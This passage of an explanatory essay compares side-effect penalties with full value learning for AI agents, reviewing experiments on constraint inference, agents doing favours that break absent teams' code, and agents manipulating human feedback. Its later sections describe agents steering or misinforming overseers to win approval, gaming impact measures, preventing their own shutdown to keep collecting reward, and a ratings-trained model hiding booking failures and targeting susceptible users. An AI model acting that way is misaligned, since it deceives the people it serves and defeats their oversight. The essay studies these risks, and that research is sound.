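One might object that average human judgement was never good enough. Barnett replied by citing Yudkowsky's own essay about the Outcome Pump, which presents the difficulty as describing all the judgements *you* would make about your mother's rescue. An ordinary person can make those judgements. This reading seems fair, since most of the essay's examples need common sense more than exceptional moral insight.

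Yudkowsky replied that the hard part was making an AI prefer what people approve of, not predicting it. Complexity matters because designers have no dependable way to put a goal into an AI's preferences, and doing so is harder for a complicated goal than for one they could specify with a single bit. Soares added that GPT-4's answers to everyday dilemmas didn't address the hard part of specifying values. It is easy to know to call an ambulance when a woman is in labour and your car has a flat tyre. Soares was looking for concepts that would still be good after a powerful system had optimised for them.

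Some replies to Barnett's post debated how long a message pointing to human values would need to be. With a capable language model, a designer can point to human values with one line of code that asks the model what is good. A critic objected that code to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers would be just as short. Others thought the comparison was unfair, because a stranger would be slow and know little about the decision, while a language model could be part of the same system and use everything it knew.

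For side effects, the second group has the better argument. A predictor with access to the robot's whole plan has a much better chance of telling whether the robot will break anything than a stranger who doesn't know where it is going. But the line of code only provides answers, and the agent may still search for a plan on which those answers are wrong.

Another commenter asked what evidence could show that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. A language model's knowledge can also carry over into training, because developers often start a reward model, which scores an AI's outputs as a person would, from a copy of a language model. Stephen McAleese pointed out that the reward model should then contain all of the language model's knowledge. Vojta Kovarik agreed that current models care about people's preferences in some sense, but thought the problem was getting powerful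 AIs to care robustly, even under much stronger optimisation. He said he would be more optimistic if developers could, without filtering inputs or outputs, stop users from tricking models into ignoring their safeguards.

An agent doesn't have to care about vases if a separate predictor can block any plan that breaks one. A side-effect penalty then depends less on solving the problem Yudkowsky described. But the agent may still gain from breaking a vase, so the designer has to rely on the predictor or restrain the search.

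### Favours that hurt an absent team

The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that a model often called an action harmful when testers asked about it separately, but still took it during a test. *The Helpful Agent Problem* has more detailed results on what agents do when a change helps one party and hurts another.

Its main experiment puts two copies of a language model, Alice and Bob, in a shared codebase. Each has its own task and can edit only the files it owns. When one needs a change to the other's file, it is supposed to ask a reviewer, who approves only changes that don't hurt absent teams. The reviewer is available for two warm-up tasks but unavailable for the remaining ten. The file's owner can still make the change, although nobody has told it to help and it gains nothing by doing so.

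On some tasks, the obvious way to do the favour breaks an absent team's service. These trap tasks always have a safe alternative that works just as well for the requesting agent. A favour counted as harmful if the absent team's tests failed and then passed again once the researchers undid the favour. The researchers ran each of four models 50 times with safe warm-up tasks and 50 times with traps.

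| Model | Harmful favours after safe warm-ups | Harmful favours after trap warm-ups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 49.7% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 70.3% | 52.3% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 75.2% | 42.5% |
| Claude-Sonnet-5.5 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The percentages are shares of the favours that agents completed on trap tasks. Claude often found the safe alternative, so an agent could obtain the knowledge the task required. But by default the agents didn't know about the harm to absent teams, and it didn't affect their scores. The other three models may have failed to foresee the damage, or foreseen it and gone ahead. The experiment recorded what the agents did, which doesn't distinguish these explanations.

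The warm-ups give some hope that agents can learn which side effects matter from a few examples. After two trap tasks with the reviewer present, the harmful share fell by about half for GPT, a quarter for DeepSeek and two fifths for Gemini. The agents may have learned from seeing which changes the reviewer approved.

The researchers then tested three ways to reduce the harm, using only GPT and 20 runs of ten trap tasks for each method. The first penalised harmful favours. In the other two, an automatic check reported failures, either by listing every file edited in the previous round or by identifying the exact code that had caused the failure. All three methods cut the harmful share of favours roughly in half. The number of favours also changed, so the results are easier to compare per 100 tasks.

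| Method | Harmful favours per 100 tasks | Safe favours per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 43.5 |
| Penalty for harm | 17 | 53.5 |
| List of edited files | 21 | 61.5 |
| Exact cause of failure | 18 | 69 |

Counted this way, the penalty prevented about as much harm as reporting the exact cause, but agents that got the report did more useful favours. The two methods overlap, since an agent that loses points also learns that something broke. With either method, about one task in six still ended in a harmful favour, even though a safe alternative existed. The reports also arrived after the damage, which is tolerable for code that somebody can restore but not for a broken vase.

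In a separate set of runs, telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer stopped them from asking each other directly. But file owners could still see the requests in a shared channel, and they did favours on 61% of tasks, compared with 86% without the instruction. The harmful share was almost unchanged, at 44.4% compared with 44.7%. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours. Agents can follow that rule without knowing what the absent teams care about, but it also prevents harmless help, as locking every feature does in the parcel home.

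*The Helpful Agent Problem* describes a compromise that it doesn't test:

allow a change if it is part of the agent's own task, or if a safety check certifies it

The researchers prove that this rule prevents harm to third parties if the check never certifies a harmful change, and if the reviewer's approvals and the agents' work on their own tasks are also harmless. Christiano's predictor could serve as the check, but even a very accurate predictor would sometimes certify a harmful change. For code, running tests can do some of the checking, and it is more reliable than predicting what the absent team would say.

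### Are values now just as cheap?

A language model has already learned a lot about both side effects and values from human writing. One reply to Barnett said that a goal's complexity should be judged relative to what the model already knows. A designer can ask either "Would the owner object to this change?" or "How good is this outcome for the owner, from 0 to 100?" in one sentence. If the model answers both well, using the second question takes almost no extra effort. Language models therefore weaken the argument that side effects are easier to learn about because they involve less information. The difference between 10 bits and 8,769 matters much less if the model has learned most of those bits before anyone builds the robot.

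It still matters for facts the model lacks. From general human writing, the model can predict that most people would mind a broken vase, but not that this owner likes the door open on warm days or that a certain bucket contains industrial salts. Somebody has to supply these facts whether the robot is learning objections or values.

Yudkowsky suggested that low impact might be harder to get from a language model than ordinary morality. He would like an AI to value concepts such as low impact, but they "aren't part of everyday human life", so he didn't expect the model to learn them from human writing. Another commenter replied that people do discuss these ideas, and that we could use a model's understanding to define them at least roughly.

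Yudkowsky's point applies more strongly to a value-agnostic measure of impact than to predicted objections. Hardly anyone tries to minimise their total effect on the world, but people do complain about broken vases, muddy floors and borrowed things that are never returned. Language models are trained on many such complaints, so these models probably help an agent that predicts objections more than one that needs a value-agnostic measure.

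Even if objections are as hard to learn as values, a mistake does less harm in a penalty than in a goal. If a language model wrongly gave its top score to a home with a broken vase, a robot whose goal was to maximise the score would break the vase on purpose. A robot that used the same scores only to penalise drops in the score would break the vase only if that helped with a delivery.

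## Which approach needs less human data?

A language model can supply much of what most people object to, but facts about a particular home still have to come from the people who live there. Researchers could compare the two approaches fairly by giving two learners the same demonstrations, having one infer what the demonstrator wants and the other what the demonstrator avoids, and counting how many demonstrations each needs. Several experiments come close to this, but the learner that infers what to avoid nearly always already knows the task, which seems to explain much of its advantage.

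### Three walks or six

Reward inference has a basic difficulty, which is that many rewards explain the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere explains anything, because every action is then equally good. A common remedy is to assume that people choose better routes more often, though not always:

probability of a route = exp(β × reward of the route) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β measures how closely the person follows the best route. At β = 0 the person chooses at random.

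Constraint inference works out from behaviour what a demonstrator avoids. It usually takes the task reward as given and looks for prohibitions that would explain why the demonstrator passed up something better. An influential version comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who score a set of prohibitions C by

probability of the demonstrations given C = product over all demonstrations of exp(reward) / Z(C)

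Z(C) sums exp(reward) over the routes that a set of prohibitions C allows, and the score is zero if C rules out any route the demonstrator took. C doesn't change the rewards of the demonstrations, so the best C removes the largest share of the routes an unrestricted person would probably have taken. The method adds prohibitions one at a time and stops when the next one barely improves the fit. Without that stopping rule, it could forbid everything the demonstrator hadn't done.

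In the parcel home, suppose the owner always carries the parcel round the rug, which takes 10 seconds longer and so loses 1 point. If β is 1, someone in a hurry who didn't mind a dirty rug would go round only 27% of the time. Each walk round the rug therefore multiplies the odds that the rug is off limits by about 3.7. If the odds start even, three walks raise the probability to 98%.

A learner that doesn't know the owner is in a hurry has more explanations to rule out. An owner who cared about neither time nor the rug would go around it half the time, so each detour only doubles the odds that the owner cares about the rug, and the learner needs six walks to be more than 98% sure. If the owner might also enjoy the longer route because it passes a window, no number of walks through this hall will show whether the rug matters to them. Knowing the task halves the number of demonstrations needed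 in the first case and makes learning possible in the second.

### Where the head start comes from

In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) defend the assumption that the learner is given the task. They argue that most rewards amount to "do this task while not doing these other things", and that a designer can often write down the first part easily. They learn only the second part from demonstrations, and describe this as a principled way to add prior knowledge to reward inference. Their method also replaces Scobee and Sastry's list of possible prohibitions with a neural network, so that it can handle simulated robots whose state is described by over a hundred numbers.

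The assumption that the reward is known suits the side-effect problem, since the designer has already written a proxy reward. But the inference depends entirely on it. *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024) makes this explicit by sorting actions according to the known reward. If an action the expert never takes would have earned more than the expert's own choice, it must break a constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. If it would have earned the same or less, the learner doesn't need to forbid it.

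An error in the reward can therefore turn into a false prohibition. Suppose the proxy penalizes every second, but the owner doesn't mind spending a few seconds looking at a painting on the way to the kitchen. The learner observes the owner pass up a faster route and infers that something on it is off limits. The proxy in the side-effect problem is incomplete by definition, and constraint inference works best when the proxy omits only things to avoid. If it also omits things the owner enjoys, the learner has to explain their effect on the owner's behavior with prohibitions.

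Scobee and Sastry's test with people shows that the task reward a constraint-learning method starts from can itself require human data. Sixteen volunteers walked around an obstacle on a floor that the researchers had divided into one-foot squares. The method correctly identified an obstacle in the middle but also wrongly marked three squares as forbidden. The researchers had learned the task reward by reward inference from other demonstrations, in which people crossed the same floor with no obstacle, rather than writing it by hand. The human data for this constraint therefore includes both sets of walks.

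In a simulated test on a 9-by-9 grid, the number of false prohibitions also fell as demonstrations increased. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the method fitted the data very well but forbade many things that were allowed. Even with 100 demonstrations, it missed one real prohibition, on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so hardly anyone would have made that move even if it were allowed. As with the vase that Alice never went near, a learner couldn't detect the prohibition from behaviour.

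### A prohibition or a penalty

If both learners know the task, does it still help to learn prohibitions separately? Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare two methods that start from the same task reward. One infers a separate cost for breaking constraints. The other, called inverse reward correction, folds everything into a single correction to the reward, so that a forbidden action simply earns less. They prove that each method reaches a given accuracy with at most roughly this many samples, ignoring logarithmic factors:

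| Method | Upper bound on samples |
|---|---|
| Reward correction | 4γ²R²SA / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²) |
| Constraint inference | γ²σ²SA / ((1 − γ)⁶ε²) |

S and A are the numbers of states and actions, R is the largest possible reward, and ε is the allowed error. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. The quantity σ depends on the largest cost and reward, and it grows when the expert's choice is only slightly better or worse than some alternative.

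Both bounds grow in proportion to the number of states, but the bound for constraint inference is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², leaving aside σ and R. That factor is 100 if γ is 0.9 and 10,000 if γ is 0.99. The extra samples go into estimating how much better or worse each untaken action would have been, which is needed to determine what to forbid. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that constraint inference needs that many more samples. Each sample is a query to a model of the environment, used to estimate both how the environment works and what the expert does, so the bounds don't measure how many human demonstrations are needed. But they don't support the idea that prohibitions take less data to learn once both methods are given the task.

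The extra samples give the agent a result it can reuse. Suppose the owner always slows down beside the vase, losing 1 point each time. Any penalty above 1 point for clipping the vase explains this, and the learner might settle on 1.5. If the robot later gets an urgent delivery on which every ten seconds of delay loses 3 points, it will clip the vase, because not slowing down saves 3 points and loses only 1.5. A learner that had inferred "never clip the vase" would still slow down. The demonstrations fit both conclusions equally well, because they show only that the owner values the vase at more than 1 point.

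Yue and colleagues prove a general version of this for actions that would beat the expert's choice in both the old environment and the new one. A hard constraint, which allows no violations, blocks those actions in the new environment if it was learned in the old one. A reward correction fails whenever the new environment raises the value of a forbidden action by more than the correction had lowered it relative to the alternatives. With a soft constraint, which the agent may violate up to some limit, the learned cost also loses its guarantee, but it is still more robust to changes in the reward than a correction is.

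Blocking the right actions isn't enough for good performance, since an agent that copied the expert's every step would also be safe. A second theorem therefore bounds how far the agent may fall short of the best score in the new environment:

shortfall ≤ (2/η) × max(d² × sin²θ / 2, 2ε₁/κ)

Here d is the error in the learned cost, θ measures how differently the two environments respond to actions, and ε₁ is the shortfall that the new reward alone would cause. The other two symbols are constants (the paper writes κ as σ with a subscript). The theorem assumes that the true constraint stays the same and that every permitted state gets some visits. Under these assumptions, an agent can reuse a well-learned constraint if its new environment responds to actions much like the old one.

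In four small gridworlds, the reward correction learned faster in the original environment, as the bounds suggest. The researchers then made movement less predictable and raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15. Agents using the old correction broke constraints, while agents using the inferred costs stayed safe and eventually scored as well as the expert. This test rather favours constraints, because multiplying the goal's reward makes it outweigh a fixed penalty. But it is realistic for side effects, since people will want a vase left intact however urgent the delivery is.

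Anwar and colleagues had found a different failure when they transferred constraints between robots. They learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot that avoided the area behind its starting point, then applied it to a simple point-shaped robot and to a four-legged robot with two disabled legs. Both robots performed as well as an expert. A rival method based on imitation, which was also given the task reward, had matched theirs on the original robot. After the transfer, it caused no violations, but it forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint.

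### The same problem under two names

Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that for a broad class of constraints, constraint inference is reward inference. The usual method solves three problems, one inside another. It searches for a cost function c, for a multiplier λ that sets how heavily the cost counts, and for the behaviour that is best under the combined score:

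score = task reward − λ × c

Only the product λ × c affects the agent. If the set of candidate costs contains every positive multiple of each of its members, searching over c already covers every possible λ × c, so a separate search for λ adds nothing. The problem is then ordinary reward inference with part of the reward already specified.

The simpler method also works well in practice. Hugessen and colleagues tested it on five simulated robots that mostly had to stay out of part of their track. The basic version broke constraints less often than the standard constraint-inference method they compared it with. With three technical improvements, it also earned significantly more reward before the first violation. When unsafe demonstrations made up 20% to 80% of the data for one robot, both methods kept violations close to zero. The results varied a lot between runs, and the two programs also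 used different underlying learning algorithms, so Hugessen and colleagues don't conclude that reward inference is always better.

In these tests, a general method for learning rewards did at least as well as constraint inference with the same demonstrations. If learning about side effects by inferring constraints were fundamentally easier, the general method should have needed more data to do the same job. The data saving comes from already knowing the task, so a value learner that starts with the same task reward gets it too. But the value learner still has more to learn, because a goal good enough to pursue without limit also has to be right about everything that the task reward and the demonstrations leave out.

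The equivalence also qualifies the result on transfer. Hugessen and colleagues point out that an agent can take the learned cost into a new task as a constraint if it computes a new multiplier for that task. In the urgent delivery, the robot would raise the penalty for clipping the vase until clipping it was no longer worthwhile. This takes more computation but no more human data. The reward corrections in Yue and colleagues' experiments failed because the agents kept the old penalty.

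### The owner's trolley

What a learner infers from demonstrations depends partly on the demonstrator's body, even for a prohibition that sounds like a fact about the world, such as "don't hit the tree". Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish states in which failure has happened from states in which it has become unavoidable. A car touching a tree is in the first group, and a car a metre from the tree at high speed is in the second, larger group, which engineers call a backward reachable tube.

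A safe driver never enters the tube, since entering it always leads to hitting the tree. Qadri and colleagues prove that a driver told to avoid only the tree has exactly the same best routes as one told to avoid the whole tube, so safe demonstrations can't reveal which instruction the driver was following. They also prove that, under idealised conditions, constraint inference recovers the whole tube.

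Researchers tested this with two simulated cars, one of which could change its speed and direction about twice as sharply as the other. Both had to drive around a circular obstacle. The researchers collected about 200 demonstrations, either in total or for each car, with many starting points and destinations.

The constraint learned from the clumsier car covered a larger area around the obstacle, and both learned constraints roughly matched the tubes that the researchers calculated from the cars' physics.

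Suppose the parcel home's owner moves heavy parcels on a trolley that needs half a metre to stop, and so never pushes it at full speed within half a metre of the vase. A robot that can stop in five centimetres will also learn to keep half a metre away, and may then refuse to use a gap that is safe for it. A constraint learned from an agile demonstrator causes less trouble, because a clumsier robot that plans far enough ahead can add the margin it needs. If the demonstrator is only moderately agile, a clumsy robot will be too cautious, because it adds its own margin to the one it learned.

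Correcting these mistakes takes more data. Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from several systems that move differently and forbidding only what all of them avoid. They also suggest learning constraints in terms of features that don't depend on how the demonstrator moves. "The vase is broken" is such a feature, and a robot that has it doesn't need to learn from the owner how far to stay from the vase. But somebody has to choose the feature, as with the impact measures.

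### More tasks and better-chosen ones

From demonstrations of a single task, a learner can't tell whether the demonstrator avoided an action or just had no reason to take it. In *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) therefore look for one constraint that explains behaviour in several tasks. Someone who makes toast, washes up and lays the table will go almost everywhere in a kitchen, but won't break a plate during any of these jobs.

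One experiment used a maze where a simulated four-legged robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for doing so. The learning algorithm was given the reward for each of ten tasks, but not the locations of the walls. With data from only one task, it inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and then combining them didn't work either. The algorithm recovered roughly the right maze when it used the data from all ten tasks together.

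Guaranteeing the exact constraint takes far more data. Kim and colleagues' condition requires as many distinct expert strategies as there are combinations of a state and an action. With 1,024 states and four actions, that is 4,096. Each expert must also be as good as the constraint allows, and must have been able to earn more by breaking it. A weaker guarantee covers average performance on new tasks of the same general kind, and needs a number of tasks proportional to

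log(number of candidate constraints / δ) × (2T)² / ε²

where T is the length of a task, ε is the error allowed and δ is the allowed chance of failure. Suppose δ is 5%. If the learner assumes that each of ten features is simply locked or free, it has 1,024 candidates. If it allows any set of the 1,024 end states to be off limits, the bound rises about 72-fold. Assuming that features matter separately therefore saves demonstrations as well as bits.

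Having several tasks also complicates the equivalence with reward inference. Kim and colleagues scale the learned constraint differently for each task, and note that naively applying reward inference to the combined data therefore isn't enough. They also describe a method by Lindner and colleagues that doesn't need the demonstrators' rewards. It treats everything the demonstrators didn't do as unsafe and lets the agent only mix behaviours it has already seen. This removes the head start of knowing the rewards, but Kim and colleagues warn that such an agent may do very badly on a new task.

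Reward inference has been improving too. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that watches an expert in surroundings it chooses, picking those that should give it the most information about parts of the reward it is still unsure of. In the parcel home, a learner unsure about the vase might choose to watch a delivery with the vase in the way.

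Their main experiment used 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. The best version of the method learned as much from 20 demonstrations as a learner that went through the mazes in turn did from 100. It often chose unsolvable mazes. In an open maze with every goal walled off, the expert wandered at random, which showed that the reachable squares were all worth the same. Choosing carefully didn't help when all the available environments revealed the same things. The researchers also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features, and they have tested the method only in small worlds.

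The table puts these results next to one another.

| Experiment | What the learner knew about the goal | Demonstrations | What it learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scobee and Sastry, 81-square grid | The task reward | 100 | Most of the prohibitions |
| Kim and colleagues, maze | The reward for each task | Data from 10 tasks | Roughly where the walls were |
| Qadri and colleagues, car | The reward for each task | About 200 | Roughly where a crash was unavoidable |
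| Villin and colleagues, 49-square mazes | Only which features could matter | 20 | A reward that worked well across 100 mazes |

The only learner in the table that had to find the whole reward used the fewest demonstrations. This doesn't show that rewards are easier to learn than constraints, because the worlds differ in size and only Villin and colleagues' learner could choose what to watch. A constraint learner would probably also need fewer demonstrations if it could choose. But the figures give no sign that learning only what to avoid takes far fewer demonstrations. Software produced the demonstrations in all four rows. Real people are less consistent, and they may have reasons for their behaviour that no list of features includes.

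### What counts as one answer?

Answering questions can take much less human effort than giving demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues' agent would ask the parcel home's owner at most three questions, one for each feature, and the owner could answer in seconds without carrying anything. But the agent can ask so few because somebody has already given it the list of features and a full model of the task.

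In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) drop part of that assumption. Their robot knows its task and nothing about side effects, and learns a penalty from several kinds of feedback. It groups similar states together, asks about a few states from each group, and uses the answers to predict how bad each action would be in states it hasn't asked about. It chooses the kind of feedback with the highest value of

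chance of an answer / (cost × remaining mismatch) + √(log t / times used)

The mismatch is how poorly the robot's predictions still fit the answers after it last used that kind of feedback, and t is the number of rounds so far. The second term makes the robot more likely to try kinds of feedback it has rarely used.

One response can produce several labels, some of which may be wrong. The table applies the paper's rules to an example in which the robot has five possible actions beside the vase and only one would break it.

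| What the person does | Labels produced | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or disapproves one action | 1 | 0 |
| Replaces the vase-breaking action with a safe one | 5 | 3 |
| Picks the safer of two harmless actions | 2 | 1 |
| Demonstrates a safe action when the robot had planned a different harmless one | 1 | 1 |

A single correction yields five labels, but the robot assumes that every action except the replacement is unacceptable, so it wrongly rules out three harmless ones. Judging all five actions individually would take five responses and produce no mistakes. Corrections therefore require fewer responses, but they have only a slight advantage in correct labels per response, with two against one.

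People can also say how serious a side effect is. In the paper's example, breaking a vase on a carpet is mild and breaking one on a hard floor is severe, and the robot gives these penalties of 5 and 10. Without severity ratings, it treats every disapproved action as severe. Asking for ratings takes more effort per answer, but the robot is then doing some value learning, because the ratings start to supply the weights it needs when it can't avoid every side effect.

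In preference learning, people usually watch two short clips of an agent and pick the better one, and the agent learns a reward that explains their choices. Comparing the number of these choices with the number of questions about features would be mislading, because choosing between clips takes longer than answering yes or no about a vase, and the preference learner may have started without any task reward. Zhang and colleagues' agent can also stop once it has found one safe plan, whereas a preference learner needs a reward that will guide it in new situations. A fair comparison would give both methods the same task, prior knowledge and limit on acceptable damage, and measure how much of people's time each one takes.

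### Harms that hardly ever happen

Rare harms are expensive to learn about under either approach. Suppose one action in 10,000 is seriously harmful, and a learner needs 100 examples to recognise such actions reliably. If a person watches the agent and blocks harmful actions, the number of actions to check is

examples needed / rate of harm = 100 / 0.0001 = 1,000,000

A person who checks a million actions at one second each needs about 278 hours, or 35 eight-hour days, and spends nearly all of that time confirming that harmless actions are harmless.

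A preference learner needs no less human data. If each clip contains 25 actions, about one clip in 400 includes a harmful action, and about one pair in 200 has exactly one harmful clip. People must compare roughly 20,000 pairs to get 100 of these, which again means watching about a million actions. The agent would learn a lot about what people like from comparisons between harmless clips, but almost nothing about the rare harm.

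Harmful actions also become harder to find as training succeeds. If the agent learns to avoid nine tenths of them, people have to watch ten times as many actions to find each remaining one. Choosing what to check can help a great deal. If the agent can pick out a group of states where one action in 100 is harmful, 10,000 checks will find 100 examples. Anand and Saisubramanian's method does something like this by asking more about groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. But a group where the answers have matched its predictions may get only one question per round, so a rare harm there could go unnoticed for a long time.

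Demonstrations avoid part of this problem because the learner doesn't have to see any harm. It learns from shortcuts that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't, so it learns only when a shortcut is available. If the rug lies in the owner's way on only one trip in 50, collecting the three walks that would have been enough earlier takes about 150 trips. Reward inference relies on the same untaken shortcuts, so it needs just as many trips.

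Asking about a rare harm directly is the way to learn about it with the least human data. People can usefully answer "May I break the vase?" even if nobody has ever broken one. "How bad would it be if I broke the vase?" takes only slightly longer to answer, so asking directly gives the side-effect learner only a small advantage. Both questions require a person or a model to have thought of the vase first. For a harm that nobody has thought of, both learners need an example, and some catastrophes would leave nobody alive to label it.

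## Which approach is hardest for the agent to manipulate?

Asking people directly takes the least human data, but it gives the agent a chance to influence their answers. A value-agnostic measure uses no answers, so the agent can't corrupt them, but the agent may exploit gaps in the formula. An agent that learns which side effects to avoid can gain from influencing people mainly by getting permission for things they would otherwise forbid. An agent that learns its whole goal from people can gain by changing almost any of their opinions.

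Suppose the parcel robot earns 10 points if it drives over the rug and 6 if it goes round. It has to ask the owner first, and the owner's honest answer would be no. If the robot can get a yes by steering the owner, and loses 1 point for doing so, it ends up with 9 points instead of 6, so a robot that maximises its score will steer the owner. Success doesn't have to be certain. A yes is worth 4 extra points, so steering the owner raises the robot's expected score whenever it has more than a 25% chance of working.

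The robot could shape the owner's opinion, for example by insisting that stains always wash out. It could leave the owner uninformed, by asking "May I cross the rug?" without mentioning its wet wheels. Or it could choose what to ask and whom, perhaps by asking a teenager who doesn't care about the rug. The robot could learn to do all this without understanding deceit, because training favours whatever earns more points, and some ways of asking get more yeses than others.

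### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, give this problem a precise form. They consider agents that are still learning their reward while they try to maximise it. A learning process, in their sense, assigns a probability to each possible reward function, given the whole history of what the agent did and observed. For any way of behaving, this determines which reward the agent should expect to end up with:

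expected learned reward = sum over histories h of P(h | behaviour) × average reward function after h

The process is unriggable if this sum stays the same however the agent behaves. It is uninfluenceable if the reward depends only on facts about the world, which the agent can discover but not change. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable ones can still be influenced.

In the main example, a child asks only one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, then follows the recommendation. Becoming a banker is worth 10 points if banking is the right career, and becoming a doctor is worth 1 point if medicine is the right career.

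| What the parents would say | Type of process | Effect of choosing whom to ask |
|---|---|---|
| The same thing, with either career equally likely | Uninfluenceable | None |
| Either career, each parent deciding independently with equal odds | Unriggable but influenceable | May change the answer, but not the odds |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable | Decides the career |

In the third case, suppose the child loses 1 point by asking the mother. The child still asks her, because that brings 9 points and asking the father brings only 1. Asking the mother is nonetheless the worse choice for either career, because it lowers a banker's score from 10 to 9 and a doctor's from 1 to 0. The child gives up a point to change which career counts as right, as the robot does when it steers its owner. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent never wastes reward this way if its learning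 process is unriggable, but would under at least one relabelling of the rewards if the process is riggable.

An agent can still manipulate a learning process that is unriggable. For example, suppose a chess program will play white or black depending on a coin toss, and will earn a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards, so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Either way, it has a 50% chance of being rewarded for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will swap the rewards, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

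An agent can also gain by not asking. In one of their simulations, both parents would have said "doctor", but the agent treated the two careers as equally likely until it asked. It went straight for the money, expecting 4.9 points, but by the parents' standard it earned −0.1 when it could have earned 0.9. A robot's assumptions before it asks are therefore important. Zhang and colleagues' agent treats unknown features as locked, so it gains nothing by staying silent about the rug. A penalty that starts at zero and rises only when somebody objects would give the robot a reason never to ask.

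### What a yes is worth

Formally, these results apply to a learned penalty just as they do to a learned reward. Armstrong and colleagues define a reward function as anything that assigns a number to a complete history, and a proxy reward minus a learned penalty does that. If a robot can steer its owner's answer about the rug, its learning process is riggable, even if the owner's values play no other part in the robot's goal.

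Unlocking a feature only adds to the plans the robot can choose from, so its best available score may rise but can't fall. This means the robot may gain from an undeserved yes but never from an undeserved no. The designer can therefore accept every no immediately and check only the yeses, perhaps by having the robot ask again in the evening. The most the robot can gain is the best score with no locks minus the best score with locks set by honest answers. Here that is 10 − 6 = 4 points, so steering that loses it more than 4 points is never worthwhile.

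With full value learning, the direction in which the agent would manipulate people isn't known in advance. A robot that learns its whole goal from the owner could persuade them that parcels are fine on the doorstep, then get full reward for doing nothing. It might also gain by making people more tolerant of mess, fonder of robots or easier to please in some way the designer never considered. A robot with a fixed delivery task can't earn its delivery reward by influencing what the owner says.

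This limits only the robot's gain, though, and the owner can lose much more. A robot might influence the owner's answer to save a single point and break a vase the owner loved. The limit also helps less when each answer covers a lot. If Zhang and colleagues' agent lets one answer stand for all boxes, one corrupted yes unlocks every box. A predictor trained on a few hundred answers can spread an error even further. In general, the less human data a method needs, the more an agent can gain by corrupting each piece of it.

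Arbital's page on low impact discusses the same pressure under "Programmer manipulation". If programmers can whitelist consequences (exempt them from the impact penalty), the AI must somehow not prefer that they do so. It must also not seek out consequences they are likely to whitelist by mistake. This second problem can arise without any pressure on the programmers, because an agent can search for plans that people would approve by mistake, just as it can search for a predictor's errors.

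### Gaming a formula

A value-agnostic impact measure can give an agent a reason to manipulate people even though it never learns anything from them. The robot gains nothing by changing the owner's mind about the rug, because the measure doesn't use the owner's answer. But the measure does count people's reactions among the agent's effects. The same Arbital page describes a hypothetical AI that edits its programmers so that they behave as they would have if it had done nothing. An AI that plans across several tasks may also try to get its programmers to choose tasks with less impact.

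The agent can also game the measure. Krakovna and colleagues call it "offsetting" when, for example, a robot rescues a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back. In a much worse case, an AI that cures cancer might kill enough people to keep the world's death rate constant. Armstrong noticed another loophole, which needs two agents. Suppose a second robot will deliver the parcel and break the vase if the first one doesn't. The first robot then makes no difference by breaking the vase, compared with doing nothing. The same is true of the second robot, so the vase breaks and neither robot is penalized.

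A designer can't just ban offsetting, because some of it is useful. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) return to the robot that opens a door, letting in wind that could knock over a vase. We want the robot to offset this by closing the door. But if the measure compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce that penalty. In their later work, Krakovna and colleagues proposed allowing all offsetting and rewarding the agent for every moment in which the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown, so that it could keep collecting the reward.

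They suggest using a causal model to separate the consequences of finishing the task, which the agent shouldn't undo, from everything else. That would handle the rescued vase and the open door. But the same rule would also keep the agent from undoing the spread of the self-copying pink paint.

An agent can also do harm under a value-agnostic penalty without manipulating it. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and pays a penalty for each kilogram of waste. If one reaction releases ten kilograms of oxygen and another releases one kilogram of poison, the AI prefers the second. Raising the penalty can lead the AI to shut the plant down, but not to choose the reaction that releases oxygen.

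One compromise is to use the formula to decide when to ask people. Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high impact score could prompt a question to the operators, much like Arbital's list of a plan's largest effects. The agent then can't keep quiet about a large change, but it can still influence the answer or look for a harmful plan with a low score. This removes one of the three ways of steering and requires no human data until a large change comes up.

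### What happens when ratings are the goal

Language models already face this kind of pressure, because developers train many of them partly on people's ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model to get good ratings from simulated users, and it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. In one, users couldn't see whether a booking had gone through, and the model learned to hide failures. In another, only 2% of users would reward harmful replies. The model learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with the rest, so a test on typical users would probably have missed the problem.

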